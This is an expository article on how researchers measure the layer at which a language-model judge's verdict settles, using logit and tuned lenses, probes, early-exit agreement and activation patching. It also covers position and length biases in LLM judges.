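# At what depth language model judges settle their verdicts, and what this reveals

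## What does it mean for a judge's verdict to settle at a layer?

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score an answer or to choose the better of two. Developers use LLM judges in place of human raters to compare chatbots, rank models and produce training data. The model processes its input through a stack of layers and outputs its verdict after the last one. Researchers who can look at the model's internal activations can ask at which layer the verdict becomes fixed, and whether verdicts that become fixed at earlier layers are worse.

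### One judgment, followed through the network

This section uses an example from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with side length 4. Answer A is "96". Answer B explains how to calculate the surface area of any cube and ends with the formula 6s². Answer A is better because B never gives the surface area of this cube. But B is longer and looks more thorough, and the pair comes from a set designed to mislead judges.

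Suppose a judge receives the instruction and both answers, with the order to reply with one letter. The text first becomes a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. In Mistral-Small-24B, one of the open models that Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied as judges, each vector has 5,120 numbers and there are 40 layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP then transforms what has gathered at each position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

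h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what attention added, and m(ℓ) is what the MLP added. The running vector h is called the residual stream.

The model predicts the verdict token from the last position in the prompt, called the decision position. The vector there starts out as the code for whatever token ends the prompt, perhaps a colon, and contains nothing about cubes, so everything the verdict depends on has to reach it through attention. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "A" scores higher than "B", the verdict is A, and the difference between the two scores is the verdict margin.

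Only that final step produces a letter, so whether a verdict has "settled at depth 0.5", or layer 20 of 40, depends on the test a researcher chooses. One test applies the final output step early, at that layer, and checks which letter scores highest. Another changes the vector at that layer and checks whether the final letter changes. The two tests can give different depths.

The layer at which a verdict settles matters because it limits what the verdict can be based on. At layer 10, attention can fetch only what the first nine layers have computed about the two answers. If the verdict is already fixed at that point, the other thirty layers make no difference to it. A few layers are probably enough to register that B is much longer than A, while checking whether 6 × 4² equals 96 probably takes more. This is a guess about this example, but it is the reason to suspect that an early verdict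 rests on length rather than correctness.

### Formats and labels

The cube example is pairwise judging, in which one prompt holds both answers and the judge picks one. In pointwise judging, the prompt holds a single answer and the judge gives it a score, say from 1 to 5. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of LLM judges, described both formats. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), covers both with one formula, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. For pointwise judging n is 1, and for pairwise judging it is 2.

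The same model can give contradictory verdicts in different formats. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a related mismatch, the pairwise–pointwise gap, in which a judge picks a clear winner between two answers but gives them almost the same score when it rates them separately. A depth measured in one format may therefore not hold for another.

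To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that say which answer is better. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two match, and guessing gives 50 percent. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The labels themselves contain errors and matters of taste, so a mismatch is not always the judge's mistake. Four benchmarks come up again and again in this research:

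- LLMBar, by Zeng and colleagues, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often while looking better. Experts agreed on 94 percent of a sample.
- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong answer to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The labels come from checking the answers, not from human preference.
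- MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and human votes on the answers of different models.
- RewardBench, from *RewardBench* (2024), has prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer. Its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), sets three rejected answers against the chosen one in most of its 1,865 cases, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

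### Position and length

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. To test for it, researchers swap the two answers and run the judge again. If the judge now prefers the other answer, they count a position flip. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran this test on four small open models with 534 JudgeBench pairs and found flips on 32 to 50 percent of them. When they repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, so the flips came from the order and not from chance. In the original order, the judges were right on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs that did not flip and 47 to 51 percent of the pairs that flipped. Accuracy near 50 percent is expected on flipped pairs, since the judge must be right in exactly one of the two orders.

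This kind of bias is strong when the answers are close in quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare news summaries of nearly equal length. When the judges had to pick a winner, they flipped their verdicts on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, mostly favouring whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues think judges rely on position when they have little else to distinguish the summaries. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the flipped pairs were hardly more alike than the others.

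Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer answer whether or not it is better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original, which made the answers longer without adding content. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time. Counting how often the longer answer wins is weaker evidence of bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. In the summaries study, the longer summary won 74 percent of decided pairs, but 57 percent when every summary had to be close to a tenth of the article's length.

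Position and length are both surface cues, features that can sway a verdict without bearing on quality. Formatting and tone are others.

These biases look different in the newest judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five LLM judges from 2026 and found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond what chance would change. For two judges from 2024, the figures were 21 and 37 in 100. The new judges also penalise padding, even when the padded answer is better, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that flips on LLMBar fell from 32 percent with weaker models to between 12 and 15 percent with stronger ones.

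Research on depth lags behind this progress. It requires access to activations, which rules out closed models, and the judges Mukherjee and Sitaram studied are mostly from older families such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Findings about early verdicts therefore apply most directly to judges like these and may not extend to the best current ones.

### Early in the layers, or early in the text

The judge in the cube example replies with a single letter, so it has one pass through the layers to reach a verdict. Many judges write something before giving their verdict. Zeng and colleagues used a plain prompt that forbids explanation and another that asks for a brief explanation before the choice. With the second prompt, every token of the explanation gets its own pass through all the layers, and each pass can draw on the text already written. The decision position is then at the end of the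 explanation.

"Early" can therefore mean two things. A verdict is early in the stack if it is fixed at a low depth at the decision position, and early in the text if the judge's preference is fixed before the explanation has properly begun. A verdict can be early in only one of these senses. Suppose the judge has just written that only answer A gives the number. The next token is then easy to predict, and a few layers may be enough to arrive at "A". That verdict would be early in the stack but late in the text, and its low depth would not show how carefully the model had processed the two answers. Studies differ in where they take the measurement. Shaik and colleagues, for instance, recorded activations just before the verdict token, after the judge had written its reasoning.

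Writing an explanation first does not guarantee a better verdict. On the misleading part of LLMBar, GPT-4 scored 81 percent when it answered directly and 77 percent when it explained itself first. Both prompts included the same judging rules. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the explanations were often more biased towards the answer that looked better. But Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option in a single pass and write nothing. All eight had a position bias, while none of the 2026 LLM judges, which wrote explanations, had one by the same standard. The missing explanation might be the cause, but the models also differ in training and in how researchers read out their verdicts, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences.

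### The skimming hypothesis

Skimming means reaching a verdict from surface cues or prior preference, with little dependence on the content of the response. The skimming hypothesis is that a verdict that settles at an early layer is skimmed. The idea has some background in work by Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), which Feldhus and colleagues cite, where models often relied on shortcuts such as response length and skipped relating the answer to the question.

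If the hypothesis is right, a judge's early verdicts should be wrong more often than its late ones. They should also be easier to sway, for example by swapping the answers or padding one of them. In the cube example, a judge that settled early on B because B was longer should drop it once someone adds a few empty sentences to A.

Both predictions could fail. Early verdicts may instead come from easy comparisons. If one answer is in the wrong language, for example, a few layers may be enough to tell, and the verdict will be correct and hard to change. Early verdicts should then be more accurate and more stable than late ones, the opposite of what skimming predicts. Depth may also be unrelated to accuracy or stability.

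A fair test of whether early verdicts are fragile has to control for how close each call was, because close calls flip more easily whatever their depth. In most tests of the typed decision models, surface changes flipped 30 percent of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those given with a probability above 0.9. Without that control, early verdicts could look fragile just because more of them were close calls.

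### Decodable, influential, used

Even a clean result on depth leaves open what the judge based its verdict on. Mukherjee and Sitaram keep three claims apart:

1. Information is decodable from a layer if someone can predict it from the activations there.
2. A layer is influential if changing its activations changes the verdict.
3. The judge used the information if the verdict actually came about through it.

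Suppose a teacher has to award a prize to one of two essays and reads both aloud. She stumbles over the clumsy one and reads the good one smoothly, so a listener could tell from her voice which is better written. But she gives the prize to the thicker essay, so she did not use the information about quality that a listener could decode. Showing that something can influence her choice doesn't show that she normally uses it either. If a colleague had steered her by the arm towards the other essay, she would have chosen that one, even though she doesn't normally choose by the position of her arm.

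Something similar happens in LLM judges. On the misleading part of LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 46 percent of the time, worse than guessing. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 85 percent of the time, and 69 percent after the researchers removed the effect of length, position and other surface features. So the activations contained information about the better answer even though the verdicts were often wrong. The study's interventions show that changing activations changes verdicts, but Mukherjee and Sitaram say they have not shown which information the judges used.

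Saying that a judge skims is a claim about what information it uses to reach its verdict. Reading the verdict off a middle layer shows that it can be decoded there, and changing the verdict from that layer shows that the layer influences it. Neither test can establish skimming, because a judge that had properly weighed both answers by layer 20 could pass both as easily as one that had only registered their length.

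## How is the settling layer measured?

Finding the layer at which a verdict settles requires a reading at every layer, such as the letter the judge would output if it stopped there. It also requires a rule for picking one layer from those readings, for instance the first whose reading matches the final verdict. Studies use different combinations of readings and rules.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a middle layer. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. Its input is the vector h(ℓ) at the decision position, and its output is a score for every token in the vocabulary:

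lens(ℓ) = W · norm(h(ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling, and W is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In pairwise judging, researchers can subtract the score for "B" from the score for "A" at each layer to get that layer's lens margin.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final vector in a model with L layers is the vector at layer ℓ plus everything the later layers add:

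h(L) = h(ℓ) + [a(ℓ+1) + m(ℓ+1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the logit lens sets all later layers' additions to zero. At layer 20 of a 40-layer judge, it leaves out the contributions of the last twenty layers. This does little harm if those layers mostly strengthen a prediction already there. But if they add some large vector on every prompt, the output step receives a kind of vector it never receives in normal use, and the reading can be nonsense.

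Belrose and colleagues found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token at that position. For a judge prompt that ends in a colon, that token would be another colon.

Even where the readings make sense, the lens can be biased towards some tokens on every prompt. To measure this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens probabilities over a large amount of text and compared them with the average at the last layer. The gap was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differ by 0.0068 bits. If the lens is biased towards "A" at layer 5, A verdicts will seem to settle early and B verdicts late. Researchers can check for this by taking equal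 numbers of A and B verdicts and seeing whether the average margin at each layer is near zero.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both write the lens as W · h(ℓ), without the normalisation. This may only be shorthand, but actually skipping the normalisation would affect any rule that uses probabilities. A longer vector would give larger scores and therefore more peaked probabilities, even if the ranking of the tokens stayed the same.

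### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct these faults. It adds a learned adjustment for each layer:

tuned(ℓ) = W · norm(T(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

The matrix T(ℓ) and the vector b(ℓ) define an affine map, which multiplies its input by T(ℓ) and then adds b(ℓ). The vector can approximate what the later layers add on average, and the matrix can correct for differences in how layers encode information. For a judge whose vectors have 5,120 numbers, T(ℓ) has about 26 million entries per layer.

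The model itself stays fixed during training. Only T(ℓ) and b(ℓ) change, so as to bring the lens probabilities p(ℓ) close to the model's final probabilities p(L) over a large body of text. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p(L) ‖ p(ℓ)) = Σ p(L, v) · log [p(L, v) / p(ℓ, v)]

The sum runs over all tokens v, and the result is zero when the two distributions are the same.

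The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. It also carried over between related models. A lens that Belrose and colleagues trained on LLaMA worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, nearly as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. This is useful for studying judges fine-tuned from a general model, because a lens trained on the general model may also work on the judge.

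But a lens trained to match the final output may match it too early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens, but only because of b(ℓ). Without it, the two lenses gave almost the same readings. Since b(ℓ) is the same for every prompt, the advantage didn't come from anything the model had computed about the prompt. A lens trained on a judge's own prompts could have the same problem. If the judge chooses A on 70 percent of them, b(ℓ) alone can make A the leading verdict from the first layer.

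At deeper layers, the tuned lens tended to give the model's eventual answer on prompts where the logit lens gave an intermediate result that the model never stated. A settling depth measured with the tuned lens may therefore be too low. Belrose and colleagues found that the directions in the activations that most affected the tuned lens also tended to have large effects on the model's output. This rules out a lens that reads only irrelevant features, but the lens could still be reading the information that goes into a verdict before the model has combined it.

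The Jacobian lens, proposed by Gurnee and colleagues, replaces T(ℓ) with a matrix J(ℓ) and drops b(ℓ). J(ℓ) is the average effect of a small change in h(ℓ) on the model's final vectors at the same position and later ones, estimated from a thousand prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, this lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at deeper ones. It predicts the next token worse than the other two lenses at most layers, so it is poorly suited to finding where a verdict first appears. In the cube example, it might help show whether a judge computes 96 itself before choosing an answer.

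None of the three lenses gave meaningful readings in the first third of the layers, so any lens-based depth below about 0.3 needs support from another method.

### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(w · h(ℓ) + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and g turns the result into a prediction. Researchers usually train a separate probe at each layer and test it on examples that they kept out of training.

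To find where a verdict settles, a probe must be trained to predict the judge's own final verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their probes on human labels, and Shaik and colleagues trained theirs to predict position flips. Such a probe works best at the layer where information about quality or instability is easiest to decode, but the verdict may settle at a different layer.

With 5,120 numbers per vector and a few hundred pairs, a linear probe can usually reproduce any labels in its training set, even random ones. To guard against this, Mukherjee and Sitaram compressed each vector to 48 numbers before training the probe, tested it on held-out pairs, and repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. On the misleading part of LLMBar, accuracy was 51 percent with shuffled labels, compared with 69 percent with the real labels after the correction for surface features.

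Barez and colleagues describe a general form of this check, the control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe to predict random labels. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The LLMBar probe is about 18 percentage points more accurate with the real labels than with shuffled ones. This difference is called selectivity. When it is low, a probe's accuracy may come from its own capacity to fit patterns.

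The shuffled-label control does not show whether a probe relies on a shortcut, however. On the misleading part of LLMBar, always choosing the shorter answer matches the human label 80 percent of the time, so a probe that detected only length would easily beat that control. The correction for surface features is therefore needed as well. Probes for the verdict have the same problem. If a judge usually picks the longer answer, a probe at layer 2 can predict most of its verdicts from length before the judge has compared the answers. Powerful probes, such as nonlinear ones, make this worse because they can compute the verdict from information the judge has not yet processed. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

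Researchers can also test whether the direction a probe found matters to the model. In amnesic probing, they remove it from the vector:

h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

They then let the rest of the model run. If the verdict changes, the information along w affected it. If it doesn't, the model may still be using a second copy of that information stored elsewhere.

### Early-exit agreement

Early exit saves computation by taking the model's answer from a middle layer and skipping the rest. To use it as a measurement, researchers also run the model to the end and count how often the answer from layer ℓ matches the final one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the decision flip rate, the share of top predictions at a layer that differ from the final prediction, so a flip rate of 20 percent means 80 percent agreement.

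Agreement is measured over a set of judgments, so it doesn't show the depth at which any single one settled. Suppose a judge's verdicts at layer 20 agree with its final verdicts on 80 percent of pairs, and the same is true at layer 21. The pairs that disagree may be different at each layer, so fewer than 80 percent may have settled by layer 20.

High agreement with the final verdict can also come from the base rate. If a judge's final verdict is A on 70 of 100 pairs, a layer that always gives A matches the verdict on 70 of them without distinguishing between the pairs. Gupta and colleagues found such a default in a task with the labels "positive" and "negative", where Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. It is therefore useful to compare a layer's agreement with that of a constant answer.

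The measured settling depth also depends on the exit mechanism. An exit through the logit lens has all the faults of that lens. Some other early-exit methods change how the model is trained, as Belrose and colleagues note, and settling depths measured in a model trained to answer early may not apply to an ordinary judge.

### Activation patching at the decision position

Activation patching copies part of one run into another and checks whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three runs. In the source run, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the target run, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the vector from the source run. If the output changes to "Paris", the copied vector was enough to produce that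 answer. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

Mukherjee and Sitaram used this method to measure causal decision depth. For the source run, they used the same item with the two answers swapped. In the cube example, "96" is answer A in the target prompt and answer B in the source prompt. A judge that prefers "96" in both orders outputs A in the target run and B in the source run. Copying the source vector into the target run at the decision position tests whether that vector is enough to make the judge output B.

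Before the first layer, the patch has no effect, because both prompts end with the same token and so have the same vector at that position. After the last layer, the patch always succeeds, because the copied vector already determines the output. In between, the copied vector competes with information from the target prompt, because every later layer can still attend to the two answers in their original order. If a patch at layer 20 flips the verdict, the information in the copied vector outweighed anything the later layers read from the target prompt.

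Mukherjee and Sitaram tried ten depths in each judge, with 8 to 12 pairs. They took the settling layer to be the shallowest depth at which more than half the pairs flipped, so five flips out of eight were enough. Ten depths locate the layer only roughly, because in a 40-layer judge they would be four layers apart if evenly spaced.

This version of patching works only when the judge's letter changes with the order of the answers. A judge that outputs A in both orders because it favours the first position has the same letter in the source and target runs, so there is no different verdict to transfer. This may be why two of the 41 judges did not reach a majority at any depth.

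Researchers can also patch single components in place of the whole residual stream. *Beyond Scores*, a study of judges that rate summaries, corrupts the input and then restores the clean output of one MLP or attention block at a time. *Beyond Scores* (2026) expresses the result as a fraction:

effect = (X_patched − X_corrupt) / (X_clean − X_corrupt)

X stands for the judge's rating behaviour. If the clean run gives a rating of 4.2, the corrupted run 3.0 and the patched run 3.9, the patch has recovered 0.9 of the 1.2 points lost to the corruption, an effect of 0.75. When the corruption hardly changes the rating, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction becomes unreliable.

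Patching the residual stream at layer 20 tests the combined effect of everything the first twenty layers have added, whereas patching a single component, such as layer 20's MLP output, tests only what that component adds. The layer with the largest component effect can therefore be well before or after the first layer at which a residual-stream patch flips the verdict.

### From readings to a settling layer

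Under the simplest rule, first match, the settling layer is the earliest layer whose leading verdict matches the final one. Mukherjee and Sitaram use this rule for lens decoding depth. With only two possible verdicts, an early layer can easily match by chance. If the readings at early layers were coin tosses, half of all judgments would match at layer 1 and three quarters by layer 2.

Last change is stricter because it takes the earliest layer from which the leading verdict stays the same to the end. This excludes early matches that occur by chance, but it makes close calls appear to settle late, because a margin that hovers around zero can change sign many times. Depth measured this way is therefore likely to vary with the verdict margin. In a study of how deep different kinds of words appear, Gupta and colleagues recorded both the first and the final layer at which a token crossed a rank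 threshold, and found similar overall patterns. So the choice of measure may matter less for averages over many predictions than for a single judgment.

A third approach is closeness to the final distribution. Chen and colleagues use it to find the tokens in a reasoning trace that settle late, whose share they then relate to accuracy. At each layer they compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the lens probabilities p(ℓ) and the final probabilities p(L):

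D(ℓ) = H((p(L) + p(ℓ)) / 2) − ½ H(p(L)) − ½ H(p(ℓ))

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D(ℓ) is zero when the distributions are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they have no tokens in common. The settling depth c is the first layer at which the smallest divergence so far is at or below a threshold g:

c = the first ℓ for which min(D(1), …, D(ℓ)) ≤ g

In their main experiments, they set g to 0.5 and count a token as "deep-thinking" if c is at least 85 percent of the way through the layers, which means layer 31 or later in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B.

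Chen and colleagues describe the running minimum as enforcing "a strict notion of settling", but it does the reverse. Take an invented six-layer model with divergences of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The prediction comes close to the final one at layer 2 and then moves away for two layers. The running minimum stays at 0.4 through those layers, so the rule gives layer 2. In fact the running minimum never affects the result, since it first reaches the threshold at exactly the layer where D itself does. A rule that required the prediction to stay close would use the largest divergence from each layer onwards:

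c_strict = the first ℓ for which max(D(ℓ), …, D(L)) ≤ g

This gives layer 5.

*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) averages the rank of the model's eventual answer over many questions at each layer, and picks the layer where that average improves most steeply. This gives one layer per model, however much the questions differ. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) counts a preference as settled once its margin is large enough and it never flips afterward. It applies this rule across the tokens of a response to find how long before the visible answer the preference was fixed, but the rule would also work across layers.

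### One judgment with four depths

Suppose a small judge with ten layers compares the two answers about the cube and ends with the verdict A. The numbers below are invented. Considering only the two letters, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin.

| Layer | Lens margin, A minus B | Leading verdict | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | A | 0.55 |
| 2 | −0.1 | B | 0.48 |
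| 3 | −0.4 | B | 0.40 |
| 4 | +0.3 | A | 0.57 |
| 5 | −0.6 | B | 0.35 |
| 6 | −0.2 | B | 0.45 |
| 7 | +0.5 | A | 0.62 |
| 8 | +0.9 | A | 0.71 |
| 9 | +1.8 | A | 0.86 |
| 10 | +2.6 | A | 0.93 |

The first match is at layer 1, where the margin is already positive. The last change is at layer 7, because the reading is B at layer 6 and A from then on. If closeness means that the probability of A is within 0.1 of its final value of 0.93, the verdict settles at layer 9, where the probability is 0.86. At layer 8 the gap is still 0.22. Suppose also that a patch from the run with swapped answers first flips the verdict at layer 5.

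Depending on the measure, the same judgment has a depth of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A researcher using first match could report that the verdict settled at once and the nine later layers made no difference, while one using closeness could report that it stayed unsettled almost to the end. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly. The patching result seems at odds with the lens, which favours B most strongly at layer 5, but the two methods measure different things. Patching tests what the rest of the model can do with the vector, while the lens tests what the final output step would do with it directly.

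Measurements on actual models can be just as far apart. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) applies three readouts to the same 30 items, each a choice between two answers. A preference between the answers' first tokens appeared in the lens margin at a median layer of 4.5. The study's own commitment measure, taken along a particular direction in the activations, gave a median of 11, and a version that counts only attention gave 15. *Hidden Commitment* interprets the gap as a sign that the token preference precedes the state its own measure detects.

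### When the lens misses information that is there

A layer can hold the verdict in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect. Imagine a judge whose vectors have only two numbers, and whose output step uses the first number as the A-minus-B margin. Layer 5 writes the verdict into the second number, as +1 for A and −1 for B, and layer 8 copies it into the first. At layers 5 to 7, the logit lens gives a margin of zero on every prompt. A linear probe at layer 5 would predict the verdict perfectly, and a tuned lens could too, because its matrix can move the second number into the first position. A patch at layer 5 would flip the verdict, since it copies both numbers.

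The *PatchLens* demonstration contains a similar case in a full-sized model. At layer 20, the logit lens at the word "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When Lincroft and colleagues patched the vector from that layer into the Colosseum prompt, the model output "Paris", so the top-ranked token was a poor guide to how later layers would use the vector. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that a tuned lens revealed the content behind a completion several layers earlier than the raw lens did. That model had an unusual design, but the choice of lens still changed the apparent depth.

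Trained linear instruments can also miss information that a layer contains. Suppose layer 5 stores two facts: whether the answer with the number comes first, and whether the question asks for a number. The verdict should be A if both are true or both are false, and B otherwise. No weighted sum of the two facts gives the right verdict in all four cases, so a linear probe trained on all four fails even though the layer contains everything the verdict depends on. A late lens or probe reading therefore shows when that instrument can read the verdict, but the information that determines the verdict may be present much earlier. Mukherjee and Sitaram give this explanation for judges in which patching works at a shallower layer than the lens does.

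### When the verdict tokens hardly register

A margin between two letters doesn't measure how likely either letter is. In the ten-layer example, the margin of +0.2 at layer 1 means that A is 1.22 times as probable as B. The margin would be the same whether their probabilities were 55 and 45 percent or 0.0055 and 0.0045 percent. In the second case, nearly all the probability is on other tokens, and the difference between A and B may only reflect a slight general preference for one letter.

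Tiny probabilities of this kind are normal at early layers. Gupta and colleagues found that the top predictions there are mostly very common tokens, such as determiners and prepositions. In multiple-choice tasks, the valid options usually rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model then switched between them in the later layers. The median onset at layer 4.5 in *Hidden Commitment* is therefore open to doubt, because it is based on comparing only two tokens.

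One remedy is to ignore the margin until the verdict tokens are the leading candidates. For a four-option question, Gupta and colleagues define the transition layer as the earliest layer at which the four letters hold the top four ranks. They checked it by patching the vector at the answer position from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched before the transition, but output "positive" or "negative" when they patched after it. Patching doesn't use a lens, so this result independently supports the transition layers found with the tuned lens. In the ten-layer example, if A and B didn't take the top two ranks until layer 6, the match at layer 1 would no longer count, and first match would move to layer 7, the same layer as last change.

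Comparing the whole distributions, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids comparing two negligible probabilities, but their threshold can be too easy to meet when the verdict is a single letter. Suppose that by layer 5 of the ten-layer example, all the probability is on A and B. The lens favours B at that layer, with a probability of 0.65, while the final output favours A, with 0.93. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is about 0.29 bits, well below the threshold of 0.5. The rule would therefore count the verdict as settled at layer 5, when the lens shows only that the judge will output one of the two letters and still favours the wrong one.

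### When a patch works before the judge has finished

A successful patch shows that enough information has reached the decision position to change the verdict, but not that the judge has finished comparing the answers. In the example with two stored facts, a patch at layer 5 copies over the fact about which answer comes first. The verdict flips because later layers combine the two facts using the copied fact instead of the original.

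Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore treat causal decision depth as an onset, the shallowest tested layer at which the patch works on most pairs. They note that the decision may still form gradually over several layers. With 12 pairs, the patch needs to flip only seven verdicts, so later layers may have restored the original verdict on as many as five pairs.

Testing whether deliberation is over would take a different intervention. Researchers could block attention from the decision position to the two answers in every layer after layer 5 and run the rest of the model as usual. If the verdict stayed the same on nearly all pairs, it would not need further attention from that position to the answers. But the later layers might still be processing information already gathered from the answers. To rule that out, researchers would also have to disable that processing and read the verdict with a method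 that decodes layer 5 correctly.

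## When do language models' predictions usually become fixed?

Most research on when predictions become fixed has studied ordinary text rather than verdicts. In ordinary text, predictions from early layers usually change, and in several recent models more than half of the predicted tokens become fixed only in the last quarter of the layers. When a model chooses among a few given options, it tends to make them its leading candidates in earlier layers and choose among them in later ones.

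### Early predictions are mostly common words

Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and used a tuned lens to read each layer's top prediction for the next token. They studied four older models, GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In Pythia-6.9B, the first layer's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, but those ten tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80 percent of the early top predictions. When the first layer's top prediction was a rare token, later layers replaced it almost every time. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

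The early predictions may be partly an artifact of the tuned lens. If a layer's vector contains little about the next word, a tuned lens can best match the final output by favouring common words. Gupta and colleagues tested for this by training a lens in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence. "The" was still the second most frequent early prediction, so the pattern is not just a result of how often the lens saw that word in training. But with the plain logit lens, rare tokens were the top predictions at the early layers. Since the early predictions depend on the lens, it is safer to conclude that the early layers contain little that determines the final token.

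The layer at which a prediction appears depends on the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. It also depends on the word's position within an answer. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict given the earlier ones, as "City" is after "New York".

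### Two phases when the options are fixed

A judge's verdict is more like a multiple-choice answer than the next word of an encyclopedia article. Gupta and colleagues gave the same four models exam questions with options A to D from the MMLU benchmark, sentences to label as positive or negative from the SST sentiment dataset, and two tasks about how sentences relate to each other. Each prompt began with four worked examples. The researchers tracked the average rank of every valid option through the layers.

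The answer options rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network. After that, Pythia-6.9B kept switching its leading option on the exam questions, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, it stayed on average with its default of "positive" until the last layer. The smallest model, GPT2-XL, had extreme preferences for particular options.

To test whether these two phases are more than an artifact of the lens, the researchers patched vectors from sentiment prompts into exam questions. If the model is still gathering options at the patched layer, the remaining layers should still be able to process the exam question and produce the letters as options. If the options are already in place, the copied vector should carry "positive" and "negative" with it. As predicted, the answers switched from letters to sentiment labels when the researchers patched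 later layers.

In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options in the top ranks. In Llama3-8B, the lens put the switch too late because the exact options filled the top ranks only after it had happened. On sentiment prompts, the lens ranked "neutral" near the top in that model's middle layers, although it was not an option. On exam questions, a lower-case letter sometimes took the place of a capital. The lens could also put a judge's switch too late if "a", "Answer" or "tie" appears alongside the two valid letters.

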